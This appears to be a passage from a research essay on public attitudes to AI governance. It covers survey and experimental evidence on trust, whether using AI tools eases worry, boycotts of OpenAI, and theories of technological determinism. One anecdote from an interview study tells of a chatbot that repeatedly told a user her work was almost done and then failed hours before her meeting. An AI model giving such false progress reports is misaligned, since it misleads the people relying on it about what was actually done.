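In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary plans for regulating AI. Each plan put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the plans differed in who held authority, the choices, made in December 2025, can help show whether people care who controls AI.

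People chose plans that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. Whether the government or companies were in charge made only about a quarter as much difference. On average, people chose plans with the government in charge in about 51 or 52 of every 100 comparisons, and plans with companies in charge in 48 or 49.

People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred that government have authority over AI, but people in India and South Africa had no clear preference and Brazilians slightly preferred the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to company control in countries where the state is less able to manage complex technology. Across all seven countries, people preferred government to have authority over AI used in policing and warfare but had no clear preference for AI used at work.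 The lack of a clear preference about AI at work fits the experiment by Kreps and colleagues, in which it didn't matter who regulated the AI.

How a company behaves may matter more. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) had people judge imaginary AI companies that differed in five ways, including reliability, data quality and transparency. Participants most trusted companies that explained their technology clearly and those that asked for public feedback and acted on it. Reliability and data quality mattered less, because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their limited use. Acting on feedback gives the public a little control over a company's direction, even if its owners stay the same.

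People may also forget about the maker once they are using a system. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), an experiment at the University of Oslo, participants were told that a new AI model came from either the United States or China, then discussed a controversial topic with it. The model was equally persuasive either way.

Distrust of AI companies may not make people reject the technology. Zhang and Dafoe's survey, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), found that Americans' support for developing AI was unrelated to how much they trusted any of the institutions that might develop or manage it. Earlier studies of genetically modified food and nanotechnology had found that people who trusted the institutions were more supportive. The survey was conducted before ChatGPT, when few people had much reason to connect AI with particular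 companies.

### Competition, open models and public ownership

None of these experiments varied the number of companies, so they can't show whether more competition would make people less worried. The AI market offers only weak evidence. Several developers were already competing closely by 2026, yet 71% of Americans still said in a poll for the Little Tech Association that large technology companies had too much power. Competition may not reassure people who can't tell the competitors apart, but the figure might also have been higher without it.

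There is little evidence on open models either. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) studied whether people in Switzerland would donate their chatbot conversations to an open-source AI project for civic purposes. Most did, but of the 102 people who could set their own terms, 69% wanted the data stored in Switzerland or the European Union. They evidently cared who held their data, even though the project was open. The study didn't compare the project with a closed commercial one, so it can't show whether openness made anyone more willing to donate.

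Public ownership of AI was popular in two polls. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public wealth fund. *Popularist Public Ownership* (Phillips, 2026), an article for a left-wing think tank, describes a poll of Democratic voters that Phillips commissioned. Far more of them supported public ownership and operation of AI than opposed it, although support was stronger for doing the same with healthcare and the electrical grid.

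People may support public ownership without caring about it very much. In the survey behind Fathom's *AI Governance*, only 36% said it was "very important" for the government to build public AI infrastructure, and 43% said the same of community input into decisions about AI. Both ranked near the bottom of the items respondents rated.

People who rely on an AI system at work may care less about who owns it than how well it performs. The obstetricians and midwives interviewed for *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* mostly didn't mind whether a company or a public body had developed software for interpreting babies' heart rates, as long as it worked. Several thought patients might accept it more readily if it came from the public sector or a university, because the public distrusts for-profit companies.

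A wealth fund is popular even though only 20% of respondents in the Public Record trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI. These findings are consistent if people mainly want a share of the money. A fund could pay the clerk a dividend every year while the companies' managers kept deciding what to build. She would gain a say only if the fund voted its shares and she had some influence over how it voted.

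## Whether useful and easy tools make people less anxious

Public ownership or an antitrust case would change who controls AI. A common hope is that neither will be necessary, because worry will fade by itself as AI tools get better and easier to use. For that to happen, four claims have to be true:

1. AI tools bring people benefits and are easy to use.
2. People who feel the benefits of a tool see less risk in it.
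3. This change of feeling spreads from the tool to AI in general, including AI that others use on them.
4. It spreads from AI to the companies that make it.

In the clerk's case, the chatbot writes good letters, so she stops worrying about its mistakes. She then worries less about the bank's screening software and about losing her job, and eventually she trusts the laboratories too. The evidence for each of these changes is weaker than for the one before it.

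### Whether people find AI tools useful and easy

The best-known theory of why people take up a tool is the *technology acceptance model*, which the American researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. It is based on *perceived usefulness*, how far a person thinks a system would improve their performance at work, and *perceived ease of use*, how far they think using it would be free of effort. Across two studies, Davis had 152 people rate four programs, including an email system and a graphics package. In one of the studies, how much people used the programs had a correlation of 0.63 with usefulness and 0.45 with ease of use. Once he accounted for usefulness, ease of use had little relation to how much people used the programs, so he suggested that ease matters mainly because an easy tool seems more useful.

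The model predicts whether people will use a tool themselves. It doesn't predict whether they approve of others using it, how anxious they are about it or what they think of its maker. If the clerk gave her chatbot the highest ratings for usefulness and ease, the model would correctly predict that she keeps drafting letters with it, but it wouldn't predict her opinion of the bank.

Users rate chatbots fairly well on both usefulness and ease. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% of whom said they used chatbots. Of those users, 61% said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said they hurt it, while 58% said chatbots helped them be well informed and 10% said the opposite. 83% were at least somewhat confident in their ability to use them. Repeated use may improve people's opinion further. In *Tailored to you*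 (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and more useful over several sessions.

Some of that confidence may be misplaced. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, daily users got 49% right and the whole sample got 48%.

Lack of interest keeps more people from using chatbots than difficulty does. Among non-users, 60% told Pew that a lack of interest was a major reason, 54% cited concern about their personal information and 45% cited doubts about accuracy. Not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason for 29%, so an easier chatbot would remove a major obstacle for fewer than a third of non-users. Two-thirds thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

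### Whether benefits make a tool seem less risky

High-risk activities often have high benefits, since people would have little reason to accept the risks otherwise. But people tend to judge something as less risky the more beneficial they think it is, so someone who thinks nuclear power is very beneficial usually thinks it is fairly safe. Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami, Paul Slovic and Stephen Johnson explained this in 2000 with the *affect heuristic*, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of something by their overall good or bad feeling about it.

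Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. When they gave people little time to answer, which should make them rely more on feeling, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit got stronger. In another experiment, they told people about only the benefits or only the risks of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. People who read that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although the text hadn't mentioned risk, and people who read that the risk was high tended to see less benefit. Far from everyone changed in the predicted direction, however.

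This supports the claim that the clerk's good experience makes her chatbot seem safer. But the affect heuristic concerns how people judge the risk and benefit of the same thing. It doesn't imply that liking a chatbot will make a bank's screening system seem safer, or that the chatbot is actually safer. It also works in reverse, so a scandal could make a useful tool seem both riskier and less useful.

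For AI, the evidence is mostly about overall opinion. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes a German survey in which 1,100 people each rated 15 of 71 imagined developments in AI. How beneficial people thought a development was predicted their overall opinion of it much better than how risky they thought it was. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for over 96% of the variation in overall opinion. This figure is so high partly because the questions overlap, since calling a development beneficial is close to calling it good.

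Philipp Brauner, who led the German study, concluded that pointing out tangible benefits might raise acceptance more than reducing risks would. He may be right, but acceptance can rise while worry stays the same. Participants rated only a minority of the developments positively, and often saw even those as risky.

Useful AI can also worry people. Reading about government AI that worked well made people in the British delegation experiment feel less in control. In the Public Record, Anthropic found that 75% of Americans thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even for the tasks they thought it did best. A chatbot that can write all the clerk's letters is more useful to her than one that can write half, but it could also replace her more easily.

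### Whether the feeling spreads to AI in general

Researchers call it *spillover* when a change in attitude toward one tool carries over to AI in general or to the firms that make it. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, tested for it in April 2023, when many people had little or no experience with chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and the rest did not.

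People who had the conversation were less afraid of the chatbot and enjoyed it more, although they also became more critical and realistic about what it could do. They were also less afraid of AI in medicine, a familiar and concrete use. Their fear of more abstract or speculative uses did not change, and neither did their hope about what AI could do for society.

Because the researchers decided who talked to the chatbot, the result can't come from optimists choosing to use it. But with only 110 people in each of its two groups, the experiment would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 of a standard deviation. It also tested only one short conversation with a model that is weak by today's standards, and years of useful help might have a larger effect.

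*How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) describes a longer test with 52 people from a university in Singapore. They spent one week chatting with ChatGPT as if with a friend, for at least five minutes each evening from Monday to Friday, and another week writing a journal. The order was random for each person, and everyone filled in a survey at the end of each week.

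Participants rated the technology's empathy at 68 out of 100 after the week of chatting and 52 after the week of journaling. Their general attitude to AI was nearly the same after each (3.37 and 3.40 on a five-point scale), as was their trust in it (3.30 and 3.25). The data appear to rule out an improvement in general attitude of more than about 0.1 of a point.

The design may have hidden a lasting effect, however. If chatting had permanently improved the attitudes of the 27 people who did it first, their answers after journaling would have been better too, and the two weeks would have looked alike. A survey before the first week would have helped detect this, but the researchers didn't run one. The students were also making friendly conversation rather than getting work done.

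Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran the longest experiment, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. In the summer of 2024, they had 89 people use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, mainly to talk about personal struggles, stress and relationships. Another 60 carried on as usual. The daily users became significantly more attached to the AI over the five weeks.

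A year later, 114 of the 149 participants took another survey, which Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) analyzed in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*. People who had used a chatbot daily averaged 3.71 out of 5 for positive attitudes to AI and 3.21 for negative attitudes, compared with 3.55 and 3.11 for the others. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Over the year, positive attitudes in the whole sample fell from 3.90 to 3.65 and negative attitudes fell from 3.54 to 3.17, while people reported becoming more dependent on AI. Without the comparison group, the fall in negative attitudes might have looked like an effect of using chatbots daily.

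Suh and colleagues compared groups of 69 and 45 people, so they could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The comparison group was also free to use AI throughout, so by 2025 the two groups may have had similar habits. The sample was unusual because Chandra and colleagues had deliberately recruited many people who were lonely or had a mental health condition.

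Two other studies fit the pattern of narrow spillover. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* compares surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. People who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to go from undecided about AI in healthcare to seeing benefits in it, while the population as a whole grew more cautious. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025) tested four AI features for online discussion in an experiment. None significantly changed whether participants thought AI could make discussions less polarizing, although one came close.

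### What daily users gain

Short experiments can't show what people feel once AI is part of their routine. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* is better suited to that because it covers 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Most of the researchers were from Google's Jigsaw unit and a research firm called Gemic. Between April and June 2025, participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, and the researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices.

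Most participants felt that AI had increased their *agency*, which the researchers define as the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world around them. They distinguished five kinds of agency. The names in the table are pseudonyms.

| Kind of agency | What people felt better able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Complete tasks | Liam photographed a broken door to learn the name of a part |
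| Cognitive | Think clearly and form opinions | Lazar structured his thoughts about philosophy |
| Affective | Understand and manage emotions | Angela got some clarity when she was angry |
| Relational | Deal with other people | Teddy studied an interviewer's personality profile |
| Structural | Deal with institutions and complex systems | Koh tested whether his son's clinicians knew their subject |

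People who felt these gains forgave serious errors. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was almost done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she thought it had helped her with much bigger things, including leaving a religious cult. Sal, a medical student, got a made-up figure when he asked for investment advice and laughed it off, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

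This is good evidence that felt benefits can outweigh a tool's known faults. It is also a reason to doubt that making chatbots more accurate will calm people much, since these users had already stopped minding the errors. Some had new worries instead. Travis, who used AI for data analysis, noticed that he wanted to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum, and he feared "getting dumb".

The gains rarely extended to society. Most participants were very skeptical about AI's effects on it, and mentioned loneliness, job losses and even human extinction. Elsa, an actor and writer in Germany, felt powerless. "I can't stop it," she said. "It's just going to happen." Structural agency, the kind closest to control over exposure, was the kind people reported gaining least. Koh could question his son's clinicians with more confidence, but participants generally did not feel that AI gave them any influence over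 the labor market, the government or the technology itself.

The participants had built AI into their lives and liked what it did for them, so if personal benefits easily made people more positive about AI's effect on society, the interviews should have shown it. But the study didn't include people who avoid AI, and it had no earlier interviews for comparison. Some participants may have been even more worried before they started using AI.

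### Why users worry less than non-users

In most surveys, people who use AI a lot are less worried about it. For example, Anthropic found in the Public Record that 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI. Daily users at work were also less worried that people will become unable to think for themselves (46%, compared with 62% of non-users).

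Anthropic suggests that experience may teach people to work with AI, or show them its limits. Both are possible, but the gap between users and non-users could also be a *selection effect*, meaning that the two groups already differed before the users tried the tool. Suppose people are either optimists or pessimists, and using AI has no effect on either. 40% of optimists and 80% of pessimists worry about losing jobs to AI. Optimists are more eager to try AI, so they make up 65% of users but only 25% of non-users. As a result, 54% of users and 70% of non-users worry about losing jobs to AI, even though using it changed no one's views.

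| Group | Optimists (40% worried) | Pessimists (80% worried) | Share of the group who worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 65% | 35% | 0.65 × 40% + 0.35 × 80% = 54% |
| Non-users | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 80% = 70% |

These are exactly the shares in the Public Record, although nobody in the example became any calmer by using AI. The gap is the difference in the share of optimists multiplied by the difference in how much the two kinds of people worry:

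(65% − 25%) × (80% − 40%) = 16 percentage points

If optimists made up 55% of users instead, selection alone would leave 58% of users worried, and use would have to lower worry by four points to produce the 54%. If optimists made up 75%, selection alone would leave 50% worried, and use would have to raise worry by four points. A single survey can't distinguish between these cases.

The numbers in the example are invented, but selection on this scale is plausible. Anthropic found that 6% of Americans use AI every day both at work and at home. Nearly two-thirds of this group said they try new technology before most people or adopt it early, compared with 30% of the public. These daily users were also less worried about every harm on the list. Anthropic thinks this probably reflects the outlook of early adopters.

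*The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports research on people who oppose AI on moral grounds. People with stronger moral objections used AI much less, and their objections preceded this lower use by up to 573 days. Most opponents said they wouldn't change their minds even if AI proved safe and beneficial, so better tools are unlikely to reassure them.

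The gap between users and non-users also depends on the question. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults from June and July. Light users had used AI between once and a few times in the past month, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day. The table shows the share in each group who expected AI to have a negative impact over the next ten years.

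| Expected negative impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were much more hopeful about the country as a whole but expected the same harm to jobs and privacy as everybody else. If using AI made people feel better about it in general, their views on jobs should have improved too. The similar expectations about jobs seem to contradict the Public Record, but Anthropic asked how worried people were, and a heavy user may expect AI to cut jobs without worrying because she thinks her own job is safe.

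Other surveys of workers have mixed results on whether people who use AI worry less. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, from the US think tank EIG, reports that workers who use AI are much less worried about both their own careers and the economy. Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle*, based on an older Pew survey, finds that heavy and light users are equally concerned about workers in general, but heavy users are more likely to be concerned for themselves as well. According to the University of South Carolina, people more familiar with AI tend to be more optimistic, but professionals whose work is more exposed to automation are especially alert to job losses.

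Users and non-users differ least on who should be in charge of AI. In the Public Record, 74% of people who use AI daily at work and at home wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. These daily users' preferences in eight policy areas were also almost the same as the public's. They were less likely to want development slowed or stopped, but being comfortable with AI evidently doesn't make people want to leave it to the companies.

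### More use without less worry

Worry about AI did not fall as chatbot use spread, though it should have if useful tools calmed the public. Pew Research Center found that the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The real rise may be slightly larger, because Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2024, and 52% were in June 2026. The large rise in concern came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just as chatbots became widely available.

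Respondents to Gottfried and colleagues' survey were also more pessimistic than optimistic about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, with 40% expecting it to be negative and 16% positive. Young adults use chatbots the most and were the most negative.

| Group | Use chatbots | Expect a negative impact on society | Expect a positive impact on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% |
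| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% |
| Lower income | 41% | 40% | 14% |
| Middle income | 49% | 42% | 16% |
| Upper income | 66% | 33% | 23% |

People under 30 and people with upper incomes are equally likely to use chatbots, but 48% of the younger group expect harm to society, compared with 33% of the upper-income group. Use therefore can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that someone with a secure, well-paid job has less to fear from chatbots than someone looking for a first job.

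Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports on a survey run with Bentley University, shows that attitudes can improve for a while. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, as the optimistic account would predict, but rose to 39% in 2026. Among people aged 18 to 29, it rose from 36% to 47% in one year, and the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Attitudes worsened even though fewer people than in 2023 thought AI was worse than humans at driving and at giving financial or medical advice.

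The Rutgers surveys show the same combination. The share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. Half of all adults were worried about AI, and so were 48% of daily users. Since 27% of adults use AI daily, about 51% of the rest must have been worried, only about three points more than daily users. The gap might be wider in a random sample, which Rutgers didn't have, or between daily users and people who never use AI.

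These trends are weaker evidence than they look against the idea that using AI tools calms people. Even if the whole 16-point gap in the Public Record came from use rather than selection, the 16-point rise in chatbot use between Pew's surveys would have lowered worry by only about 2.6 points (0.16 × 16). News about layoffs could easily cancel that out, so individuals may still become calmer when they start using AI.

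But by the same arithmetic, even universal chatbot use would leave most Americans worried about job loss. If the remaining 51% of adults took up chatbots and the full 16-point effect applied to each of them, the share who worry would fall by about 8 points, from 64% to 56%. That estimate is generous because it ignores selection and treats every new user as a daily user at work.

### Whether the feeling spreads to the companies

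Confidence in AI companies hasn't grown with use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly in 2026, the same share as in 2024. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that the share who trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among people under 30.

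Politics seems to affect this kind of trust more than experience does. Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to use chatbots (49% and 50%), and in 2024 they had similar confidence in AI companies. By 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in those companies. Rutgers also found a partisan split over whether AI will act in the public interest. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely changed.

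Anthropic found that people who use AI every day at work and at home trusted AI companies more than the public did. But they also trusted every other institution in the survey more, including the government. Using a chatbot is unlikely to raise trust in state and local officials, so these users were probably more trusting to begin with. The twelve-country study had a similar result. Confidence in learning to use AI was associated with trust in AI far more often than with trust in its developers.

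The clerk's experience would give her little reason to change her mind about the companies. Good letters are evidence of a company's ability but not of its benevolence or integrity, and she would need to judge those before letting it decide what to build next.

### What a decisive study would need

A convincing test would recruit several thousand people who don't use AI, give a randomly chosen half of them a good tool for tasks they care about, and follow everyone for a year or more. Before, during and after that period, it would ask both groups separate questions about how risky the tool seems, how much they worry about AI that others use on them, how much they worry about AI's effects on society, and how much they trust the companies that make it. Researchers could then see which of these attitudes the tool changed.

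The sample would have to be large. Suppose that 60% of the comparison group were worried and using the tool lowered that to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group. If only half of the people with the tool used it, the difference would shrink to 2.5 points and the researchers would need about 6,100 in each group. Measuring worry on a finer scale than yes or no would reduce these numbers, but the experiments so far had 220, 149 and 52 participants.

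Finding willing people would be even harder. Only about one in twenty of the Americans who don't use chatbots told Pew that they were very or extremely likely to start within a year. Those who agreed to take part would probably be the nonusers least opposed to AI. It would also be hard to keep the comparison group away from AI, which now appears in search results and office software whether people ask for it or not.

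Researchers can use *panel studies*, which question the same people repeatedly, to check whether people become less worried after they start using AI or start using it because they have become less worried. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, about four months apart. The overall share who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly, which could be due to chance. It rose from 46% to 54% among non-users, but fell from 47% to 40% among light users and from 34% to 29% among heavy users.

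The apparent drop in worry among users may partly reflect a change in who was counted as a user. Annenberg sorted people by how much they used AI at the time of each survey, and the share of non-users grew from 16% to 21%. If some worried people stopped using AI between the surveys, worry would have risen among non-users and fallen among users even if nobody had changed their mind. Annenberg's published results don't follow the people whose use changed. The groups are also small enough that some of the movement could be chance.

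A longer panel may help show whether changes in generative AI use tend to come before or after changes in attitude. Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues surveyed Americans six times, every two months from September 2024 to July 2025, about their use of generative AI, their knowledge of it and their attitudes to it. They have collected the data and are still analyzing it. Even if one change tends to come first, something else could cause both, such as a new job in which everyone uses AI and nobody fears for their position.

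Firms that require all their staff to use an AI tool may offer a way around the selection problem, because pessimists have to use it along with optimists. Researchers could compare how the staff's worries change after the requirement with how worries change at similar firms without one. But the staff would have lost control over whether they use the tool. If they became no calmer, the tool might have failed to reassure them, or being forced to use it might have cancelled out the reassurance.

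## What people do when they think AI cannot be steered

People can like an AI tool and still feel helpless about where the technology is going, like one German actor who told researchers, "I can't stop it." Some people who feel this way protest, some come to accept the change, and others go along with it but dislike it as much as before. Whether giving up is reasonable depends partly on how much influence they really have.

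### One cancelled subscription

Suppose the clerk pays for ChatGPT Plus and cancels because she wants OpenAI to build new models more slowly. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* lists the price as $20 a month, so the company loses $240 a year. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at roughly $50 billion at the end of November.

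$50,000,000,000 ÷ $240 ≈ 208,000,000

Her cancellation lowers OpenAI's revenue by about one part in 208 million. About 2.1 million people would have to cancel for a year to lower it by 1%, or $500 million. That is about 2% of the more than 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT.

The $50 billion is a rough figure. Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by extending the revenue from a month or some other period over a year, and OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does this. But the clerk's share would be tiny on any plausible figure, from one part in 146 million if the revenue were $35 billion to one part in 271 million if it were $65 billion. OpenAI also saves the computing power it would have used on her letters. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, so it depends on investors as well as customers.

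If actual control means how much a person's action changes the odds of an outcome, the clerk has almost none, because OpenAI is about equally likely to slow down whether or not she cancels. Her feeling of powerlessness is accurate as long as she acts alone.

Many people together could have an effect, but each of them has little reason to go first. The economist Mancur Olson analyzed this *collective action problem* in 1965. Suppose slower AI development is worth $10,000 to the clerk, losing the chatbot's convenience would cost her $100 more than she saves on the fee, and OpenAI will slow down if 2.1 million people cancel. If they all do, each is $9,900 better off. But if enough others cancel without her, she gets the full $10,000, and if too few cancel, she loses $100. Cancelling is worthwhile for her only if there is more than a 1% chance that her cancellation is the one that brings the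 total to 2.1 million, and the real chance is far smaller.

Millions of people could want AI development to slow down and still keep paying for AI products. Some join boycotts anyway because they think it is right or like acting with others, just as people vote even though one vote almost never decides an election.

Customers do affect OpenAI's revenue when they dislike the product. According to Forlini, OpenAI's revenue had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below its internal expectations, partly because GPT-6.2 was poorly received. A 20% shortfall implies a target of about $62.5 billion, and the missing $12.5 billion equals 52 million Plus subscriptions. But this pushes OpenAI to release better models sooner, the opposite of what the clerk wants. The company can't tell from a cancellation whether a customer thinks AI is moving too fast or prefers a rival's model.

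### When users have made a company back down

Users have had more success complaining publicly. In August 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed an older one, GPT-4o, for most users. Thousands of people protested within hours, and the company restored GPT-4o as an option within days.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts on X about the change. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it, for example at work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

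Lai concludes that taking a choice away from users turned their private grievances into a collective protest about their rights. That is plausible, but the data show only which complaints tended to appear together. A person who writes about losing a choice is also likely to write about having a right to choose. The posts came from 381 accounts, so they may not represent the much larger number of users who said nothing.

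The protesters' success was temporary, as OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after restoring it. In October, the company also gave way on usage limits. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, reports that it had planned to reduce how much subscribers on its $200 plan could use, but doubled the limits on several expensive plans after a backlash. Both disputes were about control over use, and OpenAI could settle them without changing what it was building.

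The QuitGPT boycott came closer to a dispute about the direction of AI. At the end of February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US Department of Defense unrestricted access to its AI. Within hours of the talks breaking down, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put OpenAI's models on the department's classified network. The campaign urged people to leave ChatGPT. *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) reports its claim that more than 1.5 million people had taken action, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports a later claim of 2.5 million.

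Both totals include people who only shared the campaign's messages. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a Plus subscription, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, or 1.2% of $50 billion. The actual loss was probably much smaller. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto imagined that ten million users left, 500,000 of them paying. That would cost OpenAI about $10 million a month, which over a year is 0.4% of the $30 billion in revenue it was then aiming for in 2026.

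OpenAI changed the agreement anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, reports that Altman called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy". According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026), the additions to the agreement were meant to prevent the use of the AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and to keep intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from relying on OpenAI's services.

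The boycott may have contributed to this, but OpenAI was also facing bad press and a rival that had just refused similar work. Altman was renegotiating the deal, not abandoning it. Much of the money that left OpenAI probably went to other companies building the most capable models, since QuitGPT recommended Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as alternatives. Boycotters can influence how one company behaves without much affecting the direction of AI as a whole.

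### Company leaders who ask for a slowdown

Some heads of AI companies have asked governments to slow the industry down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

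These leaders have far more influence than the clerk but face a similar problem. If one laboratory waits 90 days and its rivals don't, it falls behind and the rivals build the models anyway. A law would make them all wait. An agreement among the companies could too, but it might be illegal. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors.

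The companies may be less helpless than this suggests. Olson argued that small groups solve collective action problems more easily than large ones, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and can see what the others do. Five laboratories can watch each other in a way that two million subscribers can't. Saying that nobody can stop alone also gives a company an excuse to carry on. In November, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected instead that Amodei's plan was "regulatory capture", meaning that rules would end up serving the companies they govern.

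Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic too, and a deal between five American companies might not last. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only about four months behind, so a slowdown much longer than that would need other developers and governments to take part.

### Whether technology follows its own course

Some people think that nobody can steer AI because technology develops by its own logic, a view scholars call *technological determinism*. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made one of the best-known arguments for something like it in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He thought that modern societies look for the most efficient method in every area of life and adopt it once they find it. People do this without being forced, because those who keep a less efficient method tend to lose to those who don't. On this account, a bank adopts screening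 software because it is cheaper than loan officers, and other banks follow to keep up, so the software spreads through the industry without anyone having chosen that overall result.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea that technology cannot be steered. He did not think machines had a will of their own, but he thought people often adjust their goals to suit their tools, which he called *reverse adaptation*. For example, a bank that once wanted to know whether an applicant was trustworthy might start to care only about the facts its software can score.

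Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the opposite case in 1984 with the history of the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many other people thought it was dangerous. Inventors worked on both concerns, and many designs competed for years. Air-filled tires were introduced to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists didn't care about vibration, but they changed their minds about the tires when the tires won races. Pinch and Bijker argued that a design wins when the groups that matter agree that it solves their problems, and that different groups could have led to a different design.

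Winner replied in 1993 that this approach concentrates on the groups that have a say and neglects those that don't. The bank and the software company might argue for months about how a screening system should work, while the clerk, whom it affects most, has no part in the discussion. In that case some people can steer the technology but she can't, so her sense of powerlessness could be accurate even if Ellul was wrong.

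In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call *Collingridge's dilemma*. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, it is so embedded in society that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. People had already built cities around cars by the time they understood how cars affected cities.

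*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) retells one of Winner's cases that fits the late stage. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that harvests tomatoes cheaply on large farms. After an estimated 32,000 people lost their jobs, an organization representing farm workers sued the university for spending public money on it. Many people dismissed the opponents as against progress.

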